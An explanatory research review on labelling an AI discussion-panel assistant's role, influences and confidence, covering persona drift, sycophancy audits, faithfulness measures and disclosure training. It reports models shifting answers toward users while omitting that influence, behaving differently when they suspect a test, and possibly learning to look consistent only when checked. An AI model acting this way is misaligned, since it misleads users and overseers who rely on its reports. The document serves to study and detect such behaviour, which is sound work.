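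These accounts are partly compatible. A trained character could be consistent about poisoning and poorly defined on traffic policy, and I think this is the most likely case. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the character explains everything an assistant does. They discuss views in which the underlying model has its own goals, or picks whichever character suits the user.

A builder can avoid settling any of this by using the label "default answer" instead of "own view". The default answer is what the assistant says with the role removed and everything else unchanged, so anyone who can rerun the conversation can check it. It may not be an opinion. Anthropic wants Claude to keep its personal opinions on contested political topics to itself by default, so a rerun might produce a balanced overview of congestion charges even if the model leans one way.

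### Locating the character in activations

The MIT interface's scores are based on trait directions called persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract a vector automatically from just a description of the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that most of the change in these vectors happens early in a model's first stage of training, long before anyone trains it to be an assistant. This fits the view that the assistant is built from existing characters.

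The vectors vary in quality. In the earlier study of people designing their own chatbots, Karny checked the scores against the requested trait levels. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for five traits, including empathy and formality, but about 0.56 for sycophancy and 0.34 for hallucination. The later interface did much better on sycophancy, so a builder should validate each vector on the model the panel will be used with.

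A trait score doesn't show whether the assistant is in its default character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that does. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 responses per role, and kept the responses in which a judge model found enough of the role. They averaged the activations for each role and compared them with the averages for the model's ordinary behaviour:

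axis = average(default assistant) − average(fully played roles)

As with the trait scores, the reading is how far the current activations lie along this direction. The researchers found that the roles differed most along a dimension running from characters like bards and ghosts to roles like evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was 0.03 from one end of that dimension, where 1 is the whole range of roles. On the next nine dimensions it was much closer to the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from an end.

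Lu and colleagues then tracked the reading through 100 conversations on each of four topics. Each conversation ran for up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. The assistant stayed near its default during coding and writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message predicted the next reading well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reading (0.10). On the panel, the reading might therefore jump when someone asks the assistant what it is like to be an AI, and move back towards the default when the conversation returns to traffic.

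Lu and colleagues suggest using the axis as a live measure of drift, which seems reasonable. It's less suitable as a perspective label, because it shows how far the assistant is from its default but not whose view it has taken up. In their data, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the default, though the demon gave more harmful answers. "Lawyer", the role most like an advocate, was among the 50 they selected from near the default end, and models usually took on these roles while still calling themselves AI. So the assistant could switch from neutral adviser to advocate with hardly any change in the reading. None of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model.

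Longer conversations may cause drift even in coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long programming sessions and found that some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they talked about themselves. This doesn't necessarily contradict the stable coding result, since the sessions were much longer and *ContextEcho* scored the models' text instead of their activations. A single anchoring prompt largely reset the models, but condensing the conversation history didn't reliably do so.

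Models also drift from assigned roles over time. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds, and suggests that the original instruction loses influence as the conversation grows. *Attractor States* mentions an experiment in which telling AI agents to debate made their personas less stable, so roles in a panel discussion may be unstable too. The label "speaking as: advocate" could therefore be correct when the discussion starts and wrong half an hour later, even though the request for that role is still in the transcript.

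A second model can check whether each statement still fits the role. For an advocate, it should judge whether the statement supports the assigned side. The 0-to-3 scale in the study of personas across languages would be unsuitable here, because a model gets a 3 only if it plays the role fully without identifying as an AI. An assistant that says "As an AI, I'll make the case for the charge" would get at most a 2, however one-sided its argument.

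### Several voices in one chain of thought

An assistant's chain of thought may contain several views, so a builder may not find a single real one there. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models and to similar models without reasoning training. They then used Gemini-2.5-Pro as a judge to check the written reasoning for signs of dialogue. Allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1 was 21 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to shift perspective at least once, and QwQ-32B was 38 points more likely than its own. QwQ-32B was also 29 points more likely to set two perspectives against each other.

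When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite a sentence about throwing hatred into a fire, the judge identified seven voices. One proposed new wordings, and another objected when a proposal added something that wasn't in the original.

These exchanges seem to help the models reason. In a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, Kim and colleagues strengthened a feature that is active on conversational expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". The model's accuracy on a number puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%. But this doesn't show that the model contains separate thinkers, because one mind imagining a debate could produce the same text. Kim and colleagues deliberately don't choose between the two interpretations.

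Labelling the voices accurately would also be hard. To test the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. It would probably do worse on a chain of thought with seven voices, where there is no list of speakers to check its labels against.

Suppose the panel assistant argues in one passage of its reasoning that the charge would ruin small shops, then rejects this in the next. The label "considered" would still be fair, but "the assistant privately opposes the charge" would present a rejected argument as the assistant's position.

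### When the answer bends towards the listener

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks three kinds of sycophancy through a model's training: abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back, repeating the user's opinions on subjects such as politics, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. Only the first can be checked against a correct answer. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) concludes from earlier research that no single measure of agreement can capture every kind of sycophancy.

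Agreement alone is weak evidence. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models 4,950 prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks the model to agree. It counted agreement as sycophancy, though a model might have held the same opinion without prompting. The study also ran every prompt with 275 assigned personas, which is useful for a panel because a role can change how readily a model agrees. If the organisers tell the assistant to be a friendly guide, its friendliness might produce the discount.

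*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) comes closer to what a label needs, because it compares each model's independent judgement of a case with its answer to the person involved. It covers seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on moral disputes and unpopular opinions. When answering the person, the models shifted towards agreement or avoided taking a position. In the moral disputes, all seven were significantly more likely to switch from blaming the person to clearing them than the reverse. None of the models is newer than 2025, so the organisers should repeat the comparison with their own.

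A perspective label is hardest to assign when an assistant gives way to a shop owner. If the assistant is playing an advocate, the record usually contains the instruction to do so. But nobody instructs it to give way, and the wording of its reply may not show that it has.

The change may also be justified. The shop owner probably knows more about her takings than the assistant does, and an adviser who improves a proposal after hearing a good objection is doing a good job. Some newer measures try to allow for this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes one, SycoDrift, that marks each of the user's claims for validity, stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement where the user needed correcting. In local politics, people may disagree about those marks as much as about the charge.

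The assistant may also have no original answer for a self-written label to report. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied factual questions that models answered correctly until the user stated a wrong opinion. The opinion appeared in the activations several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and it biased what the model retrieved. If the same happens on the panel, the assistant doesn't first settle on the full charge and then soften it for the shop owner.

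An assistant's claim to be neutral is also unreliable. *SWAY* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic answers to moral questions changed people's decisions even when the models claimed to be reasoning neutrally. It also cites experiments in which sycophancy was substantially higher when users made statements than when they asked questions, and higher still when they spoke in the first person, as in "I oppose the charge."

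### A procedure for assigning the label

1. *Check the instructions.* Look for a role, a request to argue a side or a text that the assistant might be summarising, and record who supplied it. Then check whether the statement still fits, since roles fade. If this is all the builder has time for, the label should go no further than "asked to argue in favour".

2. *Ask again without the role.* Remove the moderator's request, leave the rest of the conversation as it was, and run it several times. The statement will often survive. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had models play characters from books and scripts, and compared each decision with what the model did when they removed the persona. For three choices in four, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character. If the discount survives,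 "speaking as: advocate" is true of the request but misleading about the sentence, and "also its default answer" should appear beside it.

3. *Ask again with a different listener.* Restore the role and change the shop owner's opinion, so that she now supports the charge. Then run a version in which she mentions the cost to shops but takes no side. This second version is needed to tell whether the assistant is responding to her point or to her opposition.

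4. *Assign the label, or mark it as undetermined.*

Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers:

| Version of the conversation | Replies that offer the discount |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 17 of 20 |
| Without the moderator's request | 16 of 20 |
| Shop owner supports the charge | 4 of 20 |
| Shop owner mentions the cost but takes no side | 5 of 20 |

The role makes almost no difference, and mentioning the cost isn't enough to produce the discount. The discount appears mainly when the shop owner opposes the charge, so "depends on a listener's opposition" would be a fair label. If the last row were 16 of 20, the label should instead be "responds to a point about shop costs". If it were 11 of 20, I would mark the label as undetermined, or run more versions if time allowed, because small samples can only reveal large differences.

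The label should also be "undetermined" when the builder can't remove the role, for instance because it is in a commercial product's hidden instructions, or when no neutral version of the listener's remark seems fair. Changing the listener can change more than the opinion she expresses. For example, if the builder replaces the shop owner with a cyclist, the assistant may reasonably talk about cycle lanes, and the missing discount would then be weak evidence of sycophancy.

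## Testing the labels before relying on them

Rerunning a conversation can show whether the label on one sentence is right, but the panel won't wait for 80 reruns after every reply. The organisers therefore need to know beforehand how often each kind of label is right. They can audit the labels by running the assistant through many test conversations, using reruns to establish what changed its answers, and comparing the results with the labels.

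For example, the label "influenced by a listener's opinion" should appear when, and only when, something like the shop owner's objection has changed the reply.

### The audit, step by step

1. *Write down what the label predicts.* Here the prediction is that without the shop owner's stated opinion, the assistant would have been much less likely to give the same answer. To keep things simple, "answer" can mean whether it offers traders a discount. The organisers also have to decide what counts as naming the opinion. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models leave out of their reasoning when they judge job, loan and university applications. Repeating a detail from the application didn't count as naming it, but dismissing it as "not a factor" did. For a live label, the organisers should treat such a dismissal as a miss, because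 "not influenced by her opinion" is false if her opinion changed the reply.

2. *Build pairs of conversations that differ in one detail.* In one version the shop owner says she opposes the charge, and in the other she says she hasn't made up her mind. Edits like this often change more than intended. Arcuschin and colleagues had one language model write the two versions and another check them for unintended differences, and the check removed 42% of the details they had planned to test. Mayne and colleagues avoided artificial edits by pairing real records that happened to differ in one or two details, but panel transcripts rarely come in such pairs.

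3. *Sample each version several times.* With only one reply per version, an assistant that offers the discount half the time at random would seem to change its answer in half of the pairs. In OpenAI's tests, Guan and colleagues take 30 replies to each version. Even then, the two shares would typically differ by about 10 percentage points through chance alone. The researchers therefore use 18 of the 30 replies to decide whether there is an effect (the difference has to exceed 1.96 times its standard error) and the other 12 to calculate the score. If the same replies did both jobs, pairs with a lucky difference would pass the check and then look stronger than they are. For 400 pairs, this step takes 24,000 replies.

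4. *Record whether the answer changed and whether the label named the opinion.* Labels vary between runs too. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, sampled 128 explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would name a hint that had changed the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts for one small model, but stayed below 50% for two others. The panel sees only one label per reply, so the organisers should record the label from a single reply, chosen at random.

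5. *Compare with an observer who sees only the answer.* Give a second model the conversation and the reply, but not the label, and ask it whether the opinion changed the reply. If it does as well as the label, the label adds nothing, which is the standard Nisbett and Wilson set for people.

6. *Reword the prompts.* Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that even a missing comma can change a model's output. The organisers should therefore include control pairs that differ only in wording. If rewording the shop owner's neutral remark changes the answer in 60 of 400 pairs, 100 changes after a stated opinion are much less impressive. They should also run some conversations with the labels switched off, because asking a model to explain itself can change its answer.

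7. *Compare with system records or activation readings.* A complete search log can settle whether the assistant looked something up. For an influence label, removing the model's representation of the shop owner's opposition is more informative than reading a probe. If the label and the reading disagree, either could be wrong, so the organisers should go back to the reruns.

8. *Repeat the audit on unseen topics and after every model update.* Arcuschin and colleagues found that the applicant's gender and ethnicity influenced decisions in all three of their tasks, but effects such as a preference for formal writing didn't consistently carry over. Results can also vary between runs of the same audit. When they repeated the loan test five times on one model, they found an effect of gender every time and of English proficiency four times.

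The audit also needs testing. Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in a model through its instructions, telling it to hide half of them and state the other half openly. Their method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly classed all 40 open ones as stated. The panel's organisers could instruct the assistant to side with traders without admitting it, then check whether the audit detects the bias.

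### From counts to error rates

Suppose the organisers finish the audit with these invented results:

| | Label names the opinion | Label doesn't name it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion changed the answer | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Opinion didn't change the answer | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Total | 75 | 325 | 400 |

They can calculate three rates from the table:

sensitivity = 60 / 100 = 60%

specificity = 285 / 300 = 95%

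correct alarms = 60 / 75 = 80%

Sensitivity and specificity are the true positive and true negative rates used in the monitorability score. A panel member would care most about the share of alarms that are correct, because that is the chance that a label on the screen is right.

Unfortunately, the 80% applies only to the audit, where the opinion changed a quarter of the answers. The organisers probably chose conversations in which an opinion was likely to matter. If b is the share of live turns in which an opinion changes the answer, then

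correct alarms = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Suppose b is 5%. In 1,000 live turns, an opinion would change 50 answers, and a label naming that opinion would appear beside 30 of them. The label would also appear beside 5% of the other 950 answers, or 47.5 on average. About 39% of the labels (30 of 77.5) would therefore be right.

On average, 922.5 turns would have no label, and an opinion would still have changed the answer in 20 of them, about 2%. The label is informative because the chance of influence is 39% when it appears and 2% when it doesn't, compared with 5% overall. A fair wording would be "possibly influenced by a listener's opinion", since "influenced" alone would overstate the evidence.

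The 39% is also imprecise. With 15 false alarms in 300 pairs, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. The share of correct alarms would be about 50% at the lower rate and 28% at the higher one. If the organisers can test more pairs, they should add ones in which they expect the opinion to make no difference, since these make the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise. They should also estimate b directly by rerunning a random sample of turns from real panels.

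### Scoring a confidence label

For a batch of confidence labels, one common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it's false, and lower scores are better. Suppose the assistant marks 100 claims "80%" and 60 of them turn out to be true. Each true claim contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each false one contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The score is

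(60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.28

If the assistant had honestly marked them all "60%", the score would have been

(60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24

It could even have scored 0.25 by writing "50%" beside everything, so the overconfident labels are worse than labels that say nothing.

Exaggerating never helps on average. If a claim has a probability p of being true and the assistant states q, the expected score is

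(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part depends on what the assistant states, and it's smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score also rewards labels that separate good claims from bad ones, while calibration alone does not. Suppose the assistant marks 50 of the claims "80%", of which 40 are true, and the other 50 "40%", of which 20 are true. These labels are as well calibrated as marking every claim "60%", but their Brier score is better (0.20 instead of 0.24), and the panel can use them to decide which claims to question first.

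### What passing doesn't show

An audit tests only the causes that somebody thought to vary. The assistant might also defer to people who speak at length or have a professional title. If no pair varies those details, a label could pass the audit and still leave out their influence.

Arcuschin and colleagues tried to widen the search by having a language model suggest the details to test. The model read 30 applications from each task and proposed features that might sway a decision, and the researchers tested each proposal on up to 2,500 applications. Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.7 percentage points more likely to approve a loan when an added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. The paper includes a pair of responses in which it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and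 as acceptable in the other. The search also found that the model QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job advertisement didn't mention languages. Earlier work on the same applications had missed this effect. But this method, too, can only find the effects of features that the language model proposes.

Testing many details makes false positives more likely. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, an audit of 20 details that have no effect would still flag about one of them. Arcuschin and colleagues divide the threshold by the number of details, so for 20 details it would be 0.25%. They also took only one reply to each version and couldn't tell which individual flips were due to chance, so they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of flips in each direction. If religion had no effect, about as many decisions should flip in favour of the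 minority religion as against it. This design needs far fewer replies per pair and works well for detecting an average influence. It's less suitable for measuring a label's error rate, because some flips happen by chance, and in those the model had no influence to report.

Causes can also interact. Perhaps the shop owner's objection changes the answer only when the moderator has asked the assistant to look for common ground. If none of the test conversations includes that request, the audit will not detect the objection's influence. Mayne and colleagues criticise most earlier tests for varying one thing at a time, and let their own test pairs differ in up to two details. Testing two details together takes four versions of each conversation, and ten details give 45 combinations of two, so the organisers would have to choose the combinations that seem most likely to interact.

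Finally, the assistant may behave differently when it's being tested. Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders suggested that models sometimes suspect a test without saying so, and an assistant that does might label its replies more carefully than usual. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that artificially written inputs may also contain patterns a model can exploit to pass. Transcripts from rehearsals with real people are therefore better test material than invented dialogues, though the assistant could still behave differently on them than in normal use.

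### Where the published measures disagree

The organisers might hope to skip all this and choose a model with a good published score for faithfulness. But *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that there is no gold standard for such scores, and the main measures test quite different things:

| Measure | What the researcher does | The explanation passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Hint mention | Adds a hint that changes the answer | It mentions the hint |
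| Filler text | Replaces the written reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the knowledge behind one step | The answer changes |
| Input attribution | Estimates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation | The same words mattered for both |
| Prediction gain | Shows the explanation to a second model | The second model predicts the first one's behaviour better |

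Zaman and Srivastava applied the first three tests to the same explanations from three small models. At least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test in every setting. Of those that failed, up to 60% passed the filler test in one setting. The unlearning test applies only if the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. Wherever it applied, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B explanations that had failed the hint test passed it. Explanations from gemma-3-4b-it did relatively well on the filler test and badly on the unlearning test, while those from the Llama models did the opposite.

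Zaman and Srivastava conclude that an explanation that omits a hint is often incomplete rather than false. Their evidence is a causal mediation analysis showing that part of an unmentioned hint's effect passed through the written reasoning. But a label that copies its reason from the text will still leave out the shop owner.

The same measure can give different results depending on the classification method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compares three methods of classifying his hint experiment. A keyword search gave a mention rate of 74.4%, the same search backed up by a panel of three models gave 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave 69.7%. For hints based on a user's opinion, the gap was much wider, with 97.3% from the search backed up by the panel and 53.9% from Claude Sonnet 4.

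Most of that gap comes from explanations that mention the opinion but present the answer as independently reached. The keyword search counts these as acknowledgements, but Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't. The choice of classifier can also change a model's ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models with the keyword search and panel, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range. This needn't be expensive, since Claude Sonnet 4 judged all 10,276 cases for about $49.

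Some measures may be faulty. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), one measure of whether the written reasoning was necessary for the answer ranked two models in the opposite order to an external check. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tries to detect such faults by editing a model's knowledge, which gives researchers better grounds for judging which of two explanations is faithful. It found shortcomings in existing measures, but its results depend on whether the edits worked.

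Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that tests based on changing the input aren't suitable for language models at all, because answers vary by chance, models react to trivial changes of wording, and a model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Repeated sampling and control pairs address much of the first two problems. The third is a difficulty for a general score of faithfulness, but less so for the panel's label. If the assistant would have offered the discount anyway because of something it learned in training, the audit should count the label "influenced by a listener's opinion" as wrong.

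The organisers should choose the test that matches what their label claims. For an influence label, that means comparing paired conversations. Guan and colleagues give a similar reason for measuring monitorability instead of faithfulness. A model that multiplies two long numbers may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, so its reasoning is incomplete, but any competent reader can still follow it.

OpenAI's release includes reusable tests, but its example program runs on simulated model outputs and comes without support. For other tests, Arcuschin and colleagues published their code and two sets of applications, and Young published his classifiers' prompts and verdicts. None of these tests resembles a public discussion, so the organisers would have to write their own conversations, but they could reuse the scoring.

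### Training a model to pass

If a label fails the audit, a developer can use the same kind of paired conversations to train the model. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, published such a method in February 2026. With hints, it works roughly like this:

1. The model answers a question that includes a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the same question without it.
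2. A second model, the simulator, reads the first answer and its chain of thought, and predicts what the model answered without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought to state the hint's influence openly. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely.

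In simplified notation, the training minimises

loss = −log P(rewritten version) − 0.4 × log(1 − P(original version))

Training worked well in the tests with hints. Hase and Potts trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on four sets of questions. On one, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, sensitivity rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. If a panel label did as well and opinions changed 5% of the answers, at least 60% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 39% in the invented audit. Training also worked much better than prompting. For another model, Qwen3-235B, the trained version scored 25 points higher than the best prompt on a combined measure of sensitivity and specificity.

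The training doesn't stop the model from following hints, and Hase and Potts didn't intend it to. In one example, a user has eaten a doughnut her husband was saving. She asks whether this was morally unacceptable and says she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model notes her opinion in its reasoning but says it is answering "no" because the act is trivial. After training, it first argues that the act was unacceptable, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gives the same answer. That admission would be useful to a panel. But the two versions give different judgments of the act, so the new reasoning may not describe how the model reached its original answer.

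The gains were much smaller when Hase and Potts trained on more varied pairs, in which the second question might ask about the least likely outcome instead of the most likely one. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points on one set of questions. On two of the four sets, accuracy improved because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because of its explanations.

Training on hints in favour of an answer also brought little improvement on hints against one. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% on hints in favour, but only from 53% to 57% on hints against. That could be a problem for the panel, since the shop owner is arguing against something. The shop owner's case is only loosely comparable, though, because some of the hints against an answer were artificial, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect.

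A model trained this way may learn to pass the test instead of learning a general habit of disclosure. It could, for example, learn to admit influence whenever a prompt mentions a professor. The penalty for false alarms discourages blanket admissions, and the training did carry over to hints the model hadn't seen. But Hase and Potts found no transfer between the hints and the more varied pairs, which suggests the skill is fairly narrow.

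Experiments with other measures also give reason for caution. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to do well on one measure and then checked the others. Among four tests that alter the written reasoning, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training on one test had no systematic effect on the others, about 36 of each 72 would improve by chance. Training on the unlearning measure improved the other measures more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions.

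Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a broader case for this kind of training, published in August 2026. They argue that developers usually score one answer at a time, although failures like sycophancy only show up when someone compares answers to related questions. They propose adding a second term to the ordinary training objective:

objective = ordinary objective + λ × average consistency

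Consistency is 0 if a group of answers fits together and −1 if it doesn't, and λ sets its weight. The consistency rule might require the same answer whatever opinion the user expresses, or an explanation that matches what the model does when a detail changes. The proposed check for confidence compares the stated probability with the model's success rate over repeated attempts, using a proper scoring rule.

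Pres and colleagues' position paper has no new experiments, and they discuss several ways the idea could go wrong. A model might become so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They also cite a study in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for the experiment. An assistant on the panel that gave the same answer whatever anyone said would pass a consistency test on opinions, but it would be a poor panellist if it also ignored the shop owner's figures on her takings. They recommend combining consistency with ordinary training for helpfulness, which should make a model less likely to become consistent in these unhelpful ways.

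Their more serious worry is that a model could learn to look consistent and well-behaved whenever someone is checking. They reply that deception becomes harder to sustain as the tests cover more situations, and that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report what it's doing. That seems plausible, but nobody has shown it yet. A developer who trains on paired conversations should therefore keep some topics, some kinds of influence and at least one measure out of training, and use only those for the final audit.

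## Using labels while people are talking

A label that passes its audit can still fail to help the panel, because people have to notice it, read it while somebody is talking, and understand it as the builder intended. Most of the evidence on this comes from people judging an AI's answers alone at a screen, and it isn't very encouraging.

### Does seeing the reasoning help?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to very hard maths, physics and chemistry problems, which most of them couldn't check. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Three others also saw DeepSeek-R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, or an argument for the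 answer that another model wrote afterwards. The last group saw arguments for and against each answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Full chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| Summary | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures only partly support this. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised both, but the 4-point rise for wrong answers could easily be chance, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The 7-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers when people saw arguments for and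 against could also easily be chance, although that format seems worth trying on a panel.

The helpfulness ratings are more worrying. People rated the one-sided argument most helpful, even though it came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer. They said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the chain of thought. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time.

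*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an answer from the effect of its explanation. People solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy improved after the answer and then levelled off, while their confidence rose only after the explanation.

Readers are also bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgement by a model, with a chain of thought that was either sound or contained an error the researchers had planted. People reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in about 16% of the sound chains, so the 39% probably includes some lucky guesses.

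Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in models' ordinary reasoning, too. If a "main reason" label leaves out the shop owner, the panel probably won't catch the omission by reading carefully. Confident wording such as "obvious" or "without doubt" cut the odds that someone would report an error by about two fifths compared with neutral wording, while people's agreement with the model and trust in it hardly changed. People who agreed with the model's verdict also tended to report fewer errors, so supporters of the congestion charge may be the least likely to question a label beside an argument for it.

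### Which step led to which

A panel that can see the assistant's chain of thought might try to work out the main reason itself. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested one skill this requires. They took chains of thought about simple arithmetic problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to choose the one the later sentence depended on.

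The 80 participants answered 50 questions each and were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%. Spending longer on a question didn't help. Even the most popular choice was correct on only 40% of the questions. Accuracy was higher for text from DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than for text from Qwen-3 (21%).

One question was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The model had written "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice for the earlier sentence that led to this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Most readers would probably have chosen the earlier sentence that restated the problem.

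The example also shows a limit of the test, which detects changes in what the model writes next but not in its conclusion. The model might well have mentioned the 60 metres a sentence later and reached the same total. So the low scores don't prove that people misjudge which facts an answer depends on. They do suggest that people can't tell how a chain of thought developed just by reading it, which is a good reason not to put the raw text on the screen and leave the panel to find the "main reason".

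### Confidence on the screen

In an experiment with about 200 people in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI showed high certainty (an average of about 5.9 out of 7) than when it showed low certainty (5.6). The AI's displayed certainty affected their confidence more than the correctness of its advice did (a partial η² of 0.12 compared with 0.03, where 0 means no effect). Explaining the AI's verdict or its uncertainty made no difference to their confidence.

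More detail about an AI's uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the other three saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right, with no significant differences.

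Participants' behaviour did change. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With a diagram of the reasoning steps, each with its own percentage, people clicked a link on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues also varied the layout and the method of estimating uncertainty across the three displays, so the amount of detail may not be the cause. Still, builders should take seriously the possibility that a well-designed display replaces the checking it was meant to prompt.

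In the largest experiment, reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users an example exchange with a chatbot, with either no indicator or one of five, including a high or low confidence label, a percentage and a set of sources. The indicators slightly changed how people rated the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that Rechkemmer and Yin similarly found that people's acceptance of an AI's answers depends more on the accuracy they observe than on the AI's stated confidence. It also cites research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate.

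*PaperTrail* (2026) comes closest to labels on individual claims. Its interface shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers about research papers. The 26 people who used it trusted the AI less than with an ordinary interface (by 0.44 standard deviations), but they did not rely on the AI significantly more or less. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance.

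Displays can help with other tasks, such as anticipating a chatbot's behaviour, which people did better when Karny and colleagues showed them trait scores. But a panel checking whether a claim about traffic is true will probably get more from a link to the evidence than from a label about the assistant.

### AI in group discussions

No published experiment seems to have tested live reasoning or confidence labels in a group discussion. The nearest test, of role labels, is *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025). In two randomised trials, groups spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI, while a bot called Alex introduced arguments that nobody had raised. Some groups saw only the bot's name, while others saw "Moderator", "AI Moderator" or "AI Participant" beside it. The bot broadened the range of arguments even when the label disclosed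 that it was an AI. This is reassuring for a label like "speaking as: advocate", but Alex's label never changed and did not describe individual statements.

Sharing more information doesn't always improve a group's decision. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 live groups chose a city for a sporting event. Members had to pool what they knew to find the best option. An AI facilitator led them to share more information, mainly by getting the least active members to participate more. But neither the AI nor a human facilitator had a significant effect on the final choice.

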